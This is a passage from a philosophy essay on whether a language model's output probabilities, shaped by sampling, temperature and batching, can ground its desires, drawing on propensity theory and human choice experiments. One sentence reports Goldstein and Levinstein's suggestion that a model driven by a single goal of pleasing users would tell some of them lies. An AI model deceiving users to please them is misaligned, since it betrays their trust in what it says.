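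In reply, Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* that propensities belong to a whole set-up, and that we can define ordinary conditional probabilities within it. In the example with the bag, the set-up has a propensity of 0.15 to yield the loaded die followed by a six, and of about 0.233 to yield a six from either die. Both propensities run forwards from the set-up to its outcomes, and 0.643 is the first divided by the second. McCurdy's *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996) also examines whether such backward-looking probabilities are consistent with propensities being dispositions.

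This reply works, but if 0.643 is only a ratio of two propensities, it does not measure a tendency of the six to do anything, so some probabilities are not strengths of tendencies. Eagle thinks that defenders of the single-case reading cannot accept this, because they wanted to explain probability as a kind of weakened causation. Suárez accepts it and gives up the claim that propensities are probabilities. On the long-run reading, 0.643 does describe a frequency, since among draws that end in a six, the loaded die will turn up about 64 per cent of the time. But in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* Suárez argues that Gillies's version of this reading faces a variant of the paradox too, because it also identifies propensities with probabilities.

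Being able to calculate a probability doesn't show that there is a matching disposition. If a researcher knows how often a model answers "poem" at each of several temperatures, they can see that answer and work out how likely it is that the temperature was low. But the answer has no tendency to lower the temperature. Identifying a disposition also requires some knowledge of what causes what.

### Can a propensity explain behaviour?

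Several of Eagle's other arguments concern whether propensities exist in a form that could explain anything. In one, Eagle compares them to the "dormitive virtue" of a sleeping drug. Saying that the drug puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so tells us nothing new about it. Saying that the die lands six about 30 per cent of the time because it has a propensity of 0.3 to do so seems equally uninformative.

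A defender can point out that the claim has some content, since it rules out a lucky run of sixes or a cheating thrower and supports predictions about throws nobody has made. Mellor goes further and requires that any difference between the chances of heads and tails be explained by some other asymmetry, such as a bend in the coin. That requirement seems right, but accepting it concedes most of Eagle's point, because the bend then explains the unequal chances. Until somebody finds the bend, the word "propensity" mostly indicates that an explanation is still needed.

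Eagle also argues that propensities inherit the reference class problem, which is that one event belongs to many kinds of event with different probabilities. Suppose Janet accepts 30 per cent of all invitations, 60 per cent of those from friends, and 10 per cent of those for a weeknight. A friend invites her out on Tuesday. Which of these numbers, if any, is her propensity to say yes? On the long-run reading, each description has its own set-up, so she seems to have several propensities at once.

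Defenders of the single-case reading say that the only set-up is the actual one in all its detail, and that it has one propensity. Eagle, drawing on Colin Howson, objects that this makes the propensity useless for prediction, because no other invitation will match this one in every detail. Alan Hájek responds by accepting that every probability is relative to some description of the circumstances. Eagle thinks this is roughly right, though it removes one reason for preferring propensities to frequencies. This relativity is less of a problem for claims about behaviour, since ordinary dispositions already come with a stimulus, and "Janet is disposed to say yes" is short for something like "Janet is disposed to say yes to friends, at weekends".

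Determinism raises a different difficulty. Giere and Mellor both hold that in a deterministic world, where the complete present state fixes everything that happens next, all propensities are 0 or 1. On their accounts, a loaded die has no propensity of 0.3 to land on six if the way it leaves the hand settles how it will land. Giere accepts this and treats such chances as a useful fiction. Eagle replies that any account of probability should cover dice, roulette wheels and statistical mechanics, a successful theory that assigns probabilities to systems obeying deterministic laws. Suárez's account allows for such probabilities. Chances can come from a deterministic process whose starting conditions vary at random, as the speed and angle of a throw do, and the die's shape and load can still explain why 30 per cent of those starting conditions lead to a six. Anyone who wants to attribute propensities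 to everyday objects or machines probably needs a similarly permissive account.

### "Disposed to say yes with probability 0.3"

Suppose now that Janet is disposed to say yes to a certain kind of invitation with probability 0.3, and that today she says no.

On the single-case reading, she had a tendency to say yes today and did not manifest it, although nothing interfered. She also had a tendency of strength 0.7 to say no. If desires are dispositions to act, her tendency to say yes is at least a candidate for a desire to accept. This leaves open how strong a tendency must be to count as a desire.

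On the long-run reading, she is disposed to accept about thirty such invitations in a hundred, which implies very little about today. Her refusal today is part of that pattern. Under Stalnaker's definition of desire, this disposition would amount to wanting a mixture of yeses and noes. Someone might want that, for example to avoid seeming too keen or too aloof, but it is not the same as wanting to accept.

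On Mellor's reading, Janet fully manifested her disposition by having a 0.3 chance of saying yes, and she would have done so just as fully if she had accepted. It is no more a disposition to say yes than to say no. Eagle notes that there may also be a separate disposition to produce a particular result, which is not sure-fire and plays no part in Mellor's account of probability. Someone who accepted Mellor's account and still wanted to find a desire behind the 0.3 would have to look for it in that separate disposition.

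## If an output has a probability, what is it that has the propensity?

Janet's 0.3 chance of accepting an invitation belongs to Janet, or at most to Janet in certain circumstances. It isn't obvious what the 0.665 chance of "poem" belongs to. The network computes the logits, the sampler draws the token, a company chooses the settings and runs everything on servers that many users share, and each conversation adds its own text. Any of these could be what has the propensity. If the propensity is the basis of a desire, the same thing should have both.

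### Four possible bearers

The network alone is the smallest candidate. Given the question about the three tasks, it produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 every time, apart from tiny numerical errors. This is a sure-fire disposition, as Mellor's reading of propensity requires. Temperature belongs to the network's surroundings, because the software applies it after the network has produced its logits. But Mellor's die displays a set of chances on every throw, whereas the three logits don't determine any chances until someone sets a temperature. Someone could reply that the distribution at T = 1 is the network's own, since developers first train a network by scoring its probabilities at that setting. Even so, the network alone would never answer "poem", because it only produces logits.

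The network and its sampler together do give answers, and at T = 1 they have a 0.665 chance of answering "poem". This is close to Popper's view that propensities belong to a whole arrangement. Temperature is part of the arrangement here, so changing it changes the chances, much as closing a slit does in the electron experiment. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They think questions about representing the world primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the model.

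A network alone cannot act, so an action-based theory of desire gives us a reason to doubt that it wants anything. This reason isn't decisive, since a completely paralysed person cannot act either and can still want things. But we know roughly what that person would do if the paralysis lifted, whereas what a network would do depends on which sampler somebody attaches to it.

A deployed product such as ChatGPT contains more than a network and a sampler. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in AI agents into layers, which include token sampling, the servers, the text that the software assembles for the network, the rules that turn output into actions, and the outside tools that respond. In its example, a customer-support agent given the same message might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another, and recommend passing the case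 to a human in a third. The product's disposition is to respond to a user's message in one of these ways, given all the layers. The temperature is as much a part of the product as the weights are if the company fixes it, but if developers can set it, it is closer to part of the stimulus, because setting it is something they do to the product.

A product may contain several networks. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that some versions of GPT-5 send different messages to different internal models. The product's chance of answering "poem" could then be an average over networks that give that answer different probabilities.

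A single conversation consists of the network and sampler working on one growing text, and it is disposed to continue that text. The chance of a given output changes as the conversation goes on. "Poem" has a chance of 0.665 before the model answers, but if the model has answered "poem" and the user asks it to repeat its choice, the chance is probably close to 1. Temperature seems to belong to the conversation's surroundings, because a developer could raise it halfway through and most people would say that the same conversation had continued.

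*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Several of these can have a propensity at once, just as a car and its engine can both be prone to overheating. It is harder to attribute a desire to several things at once, because if Janet wants a mango, we don't count a second desire that belongs to her brain.

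### Is a pseudo-random draw a matter of chance?

The sampler's random number usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a calculation that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a series of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same series. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe the model's output in two ways, which in simplified form are:

`Y ~ D(P)` before anyone has fixed the state of the generator

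`Y = D(P, R)` once the state of the generator is R

Here Y is the output, P is the network's token probabilities, and D is the decoding procedure. The symbol ~ means that Y is drawn at random, while the equals sign means that Y is fully determined, provided that the weights, the text and the numerical details also stay the same. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed that users can set for each request to make the output repeatable even above temperature zero.

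Suppose the seed produces the number 0.71. At T = 1, "poem" covers the line from 0 to 0.665 and "summary" covers it from 0.665 to 0.910, so the model answers "summary". At T = 0.5, "poem" covers the line up to 0.867, so the same seed makes the model answer "poem". Repeating the question with this seed would not change the answer at either temperature.

This gives opponents of deterministic chance a strong case. A seeded sampler is deterministic, and anyone can inspect it, so on Giere and Mellor's view its propensities are all 0 or 1, and 0.665 measures the user's ignorance of the seed. An engineer who knew the seed could run the calculation beforehand and bet on "summary" without risk. Nobody can do that with a radium atom, at least if its decay is random, as it is on the standard interpretation of quantum physics.

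The case for chance starts with the seed, which normally has nothing to do with the question. The logits explain why about 66.5 per cent of possible draws lead to "poem", and that counts as a chance on Suárez's permissive account. We can also use this explanation to make predictions about future conversations and to work out what would change if somebody retrained the network.

There is another reason to accept the permissive view, at least for desire. Suppose an engineer replaced the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures radioactive decay. Everyone would agree that the model's answers then had real chances, but the network would be unchanged and no user could tell the difference. It would be very odd if the new device made the model start or stop wanting to write poems.

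The dispute about determinism probably matters less here than what counts as the stimulus. The model has a sure-fire disposition to give one particular answer if the stimulus includes the seed, but a propensity if the stimulus is just the question about the tasks. The second description is the natural one, because people who ask which task a model would like don't normally mean "given that the generator is about to produce 0.71". However, it creates a difficulty for the strict single-case reading, because the full detail of the actual set-up includes the seed.

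### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the network and its sampler should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Users of many services still see variation because computers round numbers. They store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but one that does the subtraction first gets 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, added them in many different orders, and got 102 different totals.

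This variation in outputs comes mainly from batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would produce the same outputs again if everybody sent exactly the same requests, but a single user can't control what other people send. Many engineers have instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a graphics chip, gives exactly the same result each time.

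The resulting differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the top token when the two best scores are close. This can happen at many points in a long answer. *The Unseen Variable* reports a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that batch size and the number and type of chips changed both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

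Consistent rounding slows the model down, by an average of about 34 per cent when LMSYS measured its own version and by 61.5 per cent in an earlier report from Thinking Machines Lab. Rounding also matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it can alter the token probabilities themselves, so the chance of "poem" may differ very slightly between a busy server and a quiet one.

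In the example of the three tasks, "poem" leads by one logit, which is probably too much for rounding to overturn, so a model that answers in one word would keep answering "poem". A reasoning model might choose a different task, since rounding could change a token early in its reasoning. The product would then have a propensity at temperature zero because of other users' requests, although the network and sampler, run in isolation, would have a sure-fire disposition.

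It seems wrong to count those requests as part of what a model wants. They are more like the packing around a fragile glass than the sampler's draw is, because engineers can remove the effect of batching without changing anything else, and the favoured answer then comes up every time. If they remove the sampler's draw, they have to replace it with another rule for picking tokens.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

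Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a model does not choose when the sampler draws an output. The randomness that makes outputs vary between runs brings "indeterminacy, not authorship", even though the variation may look like choice among alternatives. For Keshet, an action is free because it is attributable to the agent as the agent's own, not because it is unpredictable.

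This is one step in a longer argument about moral responsibility. Keshet holds that only an agent who can make commitments is responsible for anything. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about things for the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C lacks intrinsic intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models also lack it, because they learn statistical relations among tokens, and nothing gives those tokens a meaning that doesn't depend on human readers.

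Random variation in a system's output doesn't show that the system chooses what it outputs. A loaded die gives varying results, and nobody thinks it chooses them. Adding a random sampler to a weather-forecasting program would make its forecasts vary without making the program an agent. So anyone who thinks a language model chooses an output, such as the word "poem", needs to point to something other than random sampling.

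However, the claim doesn't show that models have no desires or make no choices. If Janet wants a mango and a pear equally and tosses a coin to decide which to buy, the coin supplies the randomness, but she still wants fruit. Keshet also says that free will does not depend on indeterminism. If so, sampling should neither make a model an agent nor prevent it from being one. Keshet would reach the same conclusion about a model under greedy decoding, so the conclusion depends on the premises about intentionality and ownership.

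Those premises are much more contested. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Keshet could reply that these numbers still mean nothing to the model itself. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether such meaning is anything beyond how the numbers arise and what they cause, and evidence about sampling cannot settle that dispute.

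Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, wanting may not require it. A dog can want its dinner without being able to make or disown a commitment. The premise about intrinsic intentionality is a stronger objection to the idea that a language model can want something, because a desire has to be about something.

Keshet also states that training does not involve sampling, which is true when a network is learning to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, however, a model samples its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The sampler therefore helps shape the logits, which gives some support to treating the network and sampler as a unit.

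### Could the draw select a character?

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) describes a different role for the draw. A user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. The chatbot says it has one in mind and answers the user's questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot never settled on an object at the start, as a human player normally would, and the draw at the end picked one from those that were still possible.

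Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) compares the model behind a chatbot to a simulator that generates a set of characters "in superposition", meaning that many are still compatible with the conversation so far. Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how the set narrows. The model starts uncommitted to any particular set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about who is supposed to be speaking, and the text so far constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of that imagined author.

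If this is right, the 0.665 might not describe anyone's tendency. Suppose the model writes a sentence before it picks a task. In 71 per cent of conversations it sounds like a keen writer, who then picks the poem nine times in ten. In the other 29 per cent it sounds like a brisk office worker, who picks the poem one time in ten. The overall chance of "poem" is 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 0.67, though neither character picks it at that rate. A single character who picked the poem about two times in three could produce the same overall figure.

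An experimenter could try to tell these cases apart by keeping the model's opening sentence fixed, generating the rest many times, and repeating this for different openings. If the rates cluster near 0.9 for some openings and near 0.1 for others, the words sampled early on divide the conversations into two kinds. If the rates all stay near 0.67, the opening makes no difference. Clustering alone wouldn't prove that the keen writer wants anything, since a sentence about loving verse could make the word "poem" more likely without any desire.

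The comparison with twenty questions also has limits. The network's lean towards "poem" exists before the draw, whichever character the draw selects, but the chatbot had not chosen an object when it claimed to have one in mind. A reasoning model, though, could write down an object in its reasoning before the first question. If the software kept that text for later turns, regenerating the last reply would probably give the same object.

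Philosophers disagree about whether such characters can want anything. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism, the view that characters exist, have beliefs and desires, and persist because their earlier mental states cause later ones. It contrasts realism with the view that characters are illusory, which it associates with Jonathan Birch. Shanahan is more cautious than the realists about simple chatbots, but thinks a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it legitimate to speak of an agent's desires. On the realist view, a character in a particular conversation would have the desire, and the network would be more like the machinery that produces characters.

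### The objection from instability

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They discuss this problem in connection with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. A desire explains behaviour well when a system takes many different routes to one goal, but when a model's behaviour changes with slight rewording, it is hard to see what goal it is pursuing.

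Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies, and think both need more work. One is to accept the instability and say that each session produces a separate agent. If a user asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry and wants to win at chess. They think this would explain why the model does difficult tasks well within a session.

The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different outputs. The model's answers would then vary because users vary, and some of what it tells them would be lies.

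Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply, that each session has its own agent, addresses changes of prompt and is harder to apply to sampling. Two sessions can begin with the same question and receive different answers, "poem" and "summary". If each session has its own agent, the two agents were identical until the answers were sampled. Any difference in their desires must have begun at that point or later, so it cannot explain why the answers differed. The reply works better for explaining later differences, such as why one session goes on to discuss rhyme.

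A hidden desire to please the user can explain random answers if the user would be equally happy with any of the three tasks. This explanation also predicts that a user who plainly hopes for the table will get "table" nearly every time, at any ordinary temperature. If the model still answered "poem" two times in three, a desire to please would be a poor explanation. Without such predictions, appealing to a hidden goal is too easy, because some hidden goal can account for any set of answers.

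### Chalmers on quasi-desires and threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes that models have quasi-desires, setting aside whether they really have desires. A system quasi-desires something if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring it, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists would say that this is all there is to desire, but Chalmers only uses it to define the new term. In passages that Congdon quotes, he admits that quasi-desires are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-desires to cover the whole flat.

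According to Congdon's summary, Chalmers considers four candidates for what has these quasi-desires. He rejects the model itself because it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. He rejects a particular piece of hardware because it serves many users at once and a conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a "virtual instance", one running copy of the model that may be spread across several machines, because a company can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace the one the user is talking to. He settles on the thread, a series of steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before, much as memory links the stages of a person's life.

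Chalmers also answers the objection from instability. He argues that interpretation requires only a consistent core, not perfect consistency, and that current models seem to have enough of one to support many quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Where a model's behaviour is too erratic, it lacks them. This standard is reasonable, and a model that reliably tries to solve the user's puzzle clearly meets it. The two-in-three preference for poems is harder to assess, because it looks erratic across threads but may look perfectly consistent within each one.

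On the thread view, the output probability could be the share of threads that come to have each quasi-desire. If each thread sticks to the task it picks, about 66.5 per cent of threads come to quasi-desire to write a poem, 24.5 per cent a summary and 9 per cent a table, and no thread needs to have a quasi-desire of strength 0.665. But before the draw, a thread that will answer "poem" is no different from one that will answer "summary", so the quasi-desire for a poem that an interpreter later attributes to a thread may have begun with the answer it seems to explain.

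Congdon doubts that threads are stable enough for this purpose. A user can tell a model to play a villain, and its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. An engineer could in principle alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and Congdon would expect the text to remain coherent. Congdon concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. That would leave nothing for a quasi-desire to belong to, since pursuing a poem takes more than one token. But the alternation example may instead show that a thread can last longer than a token. If the text stayed coherent and kept progressing towards the poem, whatever held the pursuit together would have to lie in the conversation, because neither network produced more than half of the text.

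## Do people's choices also vary at random?

People clearly have desires, yet they sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice. If random variation ruled out desire, it would rule out many human desires too. So a model that answers "poem" only two times in three isn't necessarily too unreliable to want anything.

### The same choice again

Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an early experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran at Harvard in 1949 with ten students and five National Guardsmen. The experimenters showed each subject a poker hand and a sum of money. The subject could refuse the gamble or roll five dice, winning the money if the roll beat the hand and losing five cents if it didn't. Subjects faced the same gambles repeatedly and did not always give the same answer, so Mosteller and Nogee counted them as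 indifferent to a gamble if they accepted it half the time. They used these points of indifference to work out how much various sums were worth to each subject. The method failed for only one student, whose choices were too erratic to fit any pattern.

Later experiments repeated questions on a larger scale. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked people to make the same 100 choices between pairs of options on two separate occasions. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects repeated one choice between options they valued almost equally, and gave the same answer 70.8 per cent of the time. The paper notes that reversal rates of up to a third are common.

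*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 103 participants in Zurich chose one lottery from each of 37 pairs. Each pair came up four times, with other pairs in between. All but three participants switched at least once, though they did so much more often on some pairs than on others. Seven pairs came from an earlier experiment, in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015). One "hard" pair offered a lottery with four equally likely prizes of 38, 38, 38 and 77 tokens against one with prizes of 16, 16, 94 and 94. An "easy" pair offered 12, 14, 16 and 96 against a certain 85. On average, the Zurich participants were inconsistent on 50.5 per cent of the hard pairs, 1.5 per cent of the easy ones and 18.8 per cent of all 37.

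### Thurstone and Luce

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a way to measure sensations from judgments that fluctuate. Someone who repeatedly compares the same two lights may call one brighter on some occasions and the other brighter on others. The same idea can be applied to choice by assuming that the value of each option fluctuates around an average and that people take whichever is worth more to them at that moment. If Janet values mangoes at 3 on average and pears at 2, she usually takes the mango, but on some days she values the pear more and takes it instead. Economists call these random utility models, where "utility" means how much an option is worth to someone. Janet picks A over B when u_A − u_B + ε is above zero, where u_A and u_B are the average values and ε is the random part. The further apart the averages are, the less often ε reverses the choice.

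Duncan Luce's model of 1959 keeps the values fixed and makes the choice itself random, in proportion to them. If A has a value of 2 and B a value of 1, Janet picks A two times in three. Luce's values must be positive, so to use an ordinary scale, on which values can also be zero or negative, we can write each one as exp(b × u). The chance of picking A then takes what is called the logit form:

`P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_A − u_B)))`

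Here b is choice sensitivity, or how strongly choices depend on differences in value. If the mango is worth one unit more than the pear, Janet takes it 62 per cent of the time when b is 0.5, 73 per cent when b is 1, and 88 per cent when b is 2. If b were 0, she would take each fruit half the time.

This is the softmax formula for two tokens, with utilities replacing logits and b replacing 1/T, which is why psychologists also call b the inverse temperature. The 73 per cent equals the probability of drawing "poem" rather than "summary" at T = 1 with "table" excluded.

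Thurstone's and Luce's models can predict exactly the same choices, even though they seem to describe Janet's mind differently. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow the normal bell curve. If they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve, and are independent for each option, the probabilities match Luce's formula exactly. In that case, counting Janet's choices cannot show whether her values fluctuate or stay fixed. An engineer could also build a language model's sampler in either way, by drawing from fixed probabilities or by dividing each logit by the temperature, adding Gumbel noise, and taking the highest. Both samplers would produce the same answers with the same frequencies, and it would be strange to say that the choice between them determined whether the model's desires were steady or changeable.

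### Estimating value and sensitivity separately

We cannot work out both the sensitivity b and the difference in value from a single choice rate, just as we cannot separate a model's logits from its temperature by counting its answers. If Janet takes the mango three times in four, the difference in value could be 1.1 with a sensitivity of 1, or 0.55 with a sensitivity of 2.

Researchers get around this by using many related choices. Suppose two people each accept a dice gamble half the time when the prize is 8 cents. When the prize rises to 11 cents, one accepts 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Both are indifferent at 8 cents, which suggests that they weigh gains against losses in the same way, but the first responds more sharply to the prize. To measure this, researchers usually assume a general shape for the curve that relates money to utility, then look for the curve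 and the sensitivity that together best fit a person's choices.

These estimates can also predict choices that weren't used to produce them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each participant's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs of lotteries, each shown once. They used this to calculate how far apart in value the lotteries in each of the 37 repeated pairs were for that person. People chose more consistently when the lotteries were further apart in value, with a correlation of 0.71 across the pairs.

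Ignoring sensitivity can make noise look like a preference. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, warns that most tasks that measure risk-taking misclassify random choices as risk-seeking. For example, if the safe option is better for someone, every mistake they make counts as a risky choice. The paper concludes that cognitive ability affects how many errors people make but not how much they like risk.

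Experimenters can also change sensitivity on purpose. Konovalova and Pachur's *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously* cites a 2018 study in which Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne gave people a demanding memory task while they made decisions. The decisions involved gambles, rewards now or later, and games against other people. In all three, the memory task mainly made people less consistent and had little effect on what they preferred.

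A drug experiment by Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019), reported in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, is harder to interpret. They gave 23 rats a choice of three levers, one of which paid out more often than the others, and changed which lever was best from time to time. On some days the rats received flupenthixol, which blocks receptors for the brain chemical dopamine. The higher the dose, the more often the rats left the best lever just after it had paid out, even when they had had plenty of time to find it. In a learning model fitted to the choices, the drug lowered the rats' choice sensitivity but had no detectable effect on how fast they learned. *Computational psychopharmacology* describes a similar result in human volunteers who took sulpiride, another dopamine blocker, and leaves open what the change in sensitivity means.

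The rats may have wanted the reward as much as before and pursued it less steadily. But Cinotti and colleagues also prove that, in models like theirs, a drug that made every reward count for less would have exactly the same effect on the rats' choices. If each reward counts for half as much, the learned value of every lever ends up half as large, and halving all the values has the same effect in the formula as halving b. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* raises this problem for research on depression, where more variable choices could come from deliberate exploration or from a failure to learn what the options are worth.

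So choices alone cannot separate value from sensitivity if all the differences in value shrink or grow in the same proportion, but they can if some values change relative to others. Suppose a rat usually prefers food to water, and a drug makes food worth less than water without changing the value of water. The rat will now choose water more than half the time. Lowering the sensitivity b could not cause this, because it only moves the rate closer to half. Raising a model's temperature also leaves the most likely option the most likely, though in that case we already know that the temperature is what changed.

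### Changing desires, noise or exploration?

Whether a choice probability measures a desire depends on where the randomness comes from. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes one common view, that preferences are random and each choice reveals the preference of the moment. Janet's mood or what she has just read might change what she wants. On this view, if she takes the mango 70 per cent of the time, she prefers it on 70 per cent of occasions, but this doesn't tell us how strongly. She could badly want a mango on seven days out of ten and badly want a pear on the other three.

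Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the brain works out values noisily. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of this process, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. When the options are close in value, the evidence builds up slowly and noise more often leads the person to choose the option they value less. The model therefore predicts that people choose more slowly and less consistently between such options, and experiments have repeatedly found this. On this view, the 70 per cent reflects how much more Janet values the mango, but only relative to the amount of noise. It does not show how much she wants either fruit, since she would split her choices evenly between two fruits she valued equally, whether she loved them both or barely liked them.

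Noise can also enter after the decision, as when someone presses the wrong button. In the simplest models, these slips have a fixed probability, whatever is at stake. If Janet slips one time in ten, she will take the mango 90 per cent of the time whether she prefers it slightly or enormously. Her choice rate then shows which fruit she prefers, but not how strongly.

Agranov and Ortoleva's 2013 experiment suggests a different explanation, that people vary their choices on purpose. They told 80 students in Los Angeles that each question would come up three times in a row, and 71 per cent still gave different answers to at least one question. A change of mood is unlikely to explain this. Most of those who switched said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge between the options. In another part of the experiment, 29 per cent paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.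 If Janet chooses this way, 70 per cent is part of the mixture she wants, as it could be with her invitations on the long-run reading of propensity.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the option to do so is obvious, but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. To test this, they had participants in Zurich choose four times between the two lotteries in each pair, and afterwards pick an urn for each pair. Every urn held four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and a ball drawn at random would decide which lottery the person got. In 945 cases, people picked an urn with both kinds of ball. If they had been mixing on purpose earlier, the proportions in the urn should have matched their four choices in about 40 per cent of these cases. The rest would miss by chance, as when someone aimed to pick one lottery three times out of four but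 left each choice to chance. Only 15 per cent matched, and in roughly three-fifths of the cases the person had picked the same lottery all four times.

This is good evidence that deliberate mixing does not explain most switching when the repeats are spaced out, but weaker evidence about repeats in a row. How many people randomise seems to depend on which option costs money. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let a computer choose for free and charged subjects a small fee to choose for themselves. Most subjects randomised at least some of the time. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues charged for the coin toss instead, people took it only 4.5 per cent of the time. Both results would make sense if people who are nearly indifferent won't pay much either to choose for themselves or to have the choice randomised.

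Animals also vary their choices to explore. When the best lever keeps changing, a rat has to try the others now and then, and Konovalova and Pachur note that some young birds learn their songs by starting with random attempts. An exploring animal may pick an option because it wants to learn about it, even if it expects a better result from another. How often it picks each option then partly reflects how uncertain it is. This explanation fits the lottery experiments poorly, because participants learned nothing about their winnings until the end.

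### How far the comparison goes

The human experiments answer the objection that nothing with random outputs can want anything. They don't show that a language model wants anything, even though its outputs follow the same formula. The energies of gas molecules follow it too, as the Boltzmann distribution, and nobody thinks a gas molecule prefers low energy. We have other reasons to think Janet wants the mango, since she goes to the shop for it and is disappointed if there are none left. Even Mosteller and Nogee's erratic student presumably wanted money, although the experimenters could not measure how much. A model's output probability can't replace this other evidence.

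Randomness also enters at different points in people and language models. Konovalova and Pachur trace human variability to noise in perceiving, remembering and comparing options, to uncertainty about the world, and to slips in carrying out a choice. When a language model answers in one word, the random draw is the last step, so it resembles a slip in carrying out a choice. But the draw's probabilities depend on the logits, while the simplest models of human choice give slips a fixed probability. In a reasoning model, each draw affects the calculations that follow, so the process looks more like noisy deliberation.

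Finally, nobody sets Janet's sensitivity the way a company sets a model's temperature. A drug or a memory task can shift it, but only by changing her brain activity, and she has no setting that would remove the noise without changing the rest of her thinking.

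## If a setting changes the probability, does it change what is wanted?

An engineer can turn a language model's temperature up or down without touching the network. In the example of the three tasks, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of "poem" from 0.665 to 0.867. This fact supports an argument against basing desires on output probabilities:

1. If output probabilities ground a model's desires, then changing the temperature can change what the model wants.
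2. Changing the temperature cannot change what the model wants, because it only turns a dial outside the network.
3. Therefore, output probabilities do not ground a model's desires.

The probabilities "ground" a desire if the model has the desire because of them. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

If what a model wants is grounded in its output probabilities, a small change in those probabilities need not change what it wants, just as a suitcase stays heavy when someone takes out a sock. Perhaps 0.665 and 0.867 are both high enough for wanting to write a poem. But an engineer can set the temperature so high that all three tasks are nearly equally likely, and then the probabilities are no reason to say that the model wants to write a poem rather than a table. So on this view, some changes in temperature must change what the model wants.

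Suppose a network computes its logits once and two samplers draw from them, one at temperature T = 0.5 and the other at T = 2. It would be strange if the model wanted to write a poem under one sampler but not the other when the network's calculation is the same, so temperature might seem irrelevant to what the model wants. Someone who thinks that desires belong to the network and sampler together could reply that these are two systems that share a network. The premise that temperature is irrelevant is therefore safest for people who think that the network alone has the desires.

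### Could the dial work like a drug?

Things outside people often change what they want. An appetite suppressant, for example, might stop Janet from wanting a mango. So the fact that a setting is outside the network doesn't show that it leaves the model's desires unchanged.

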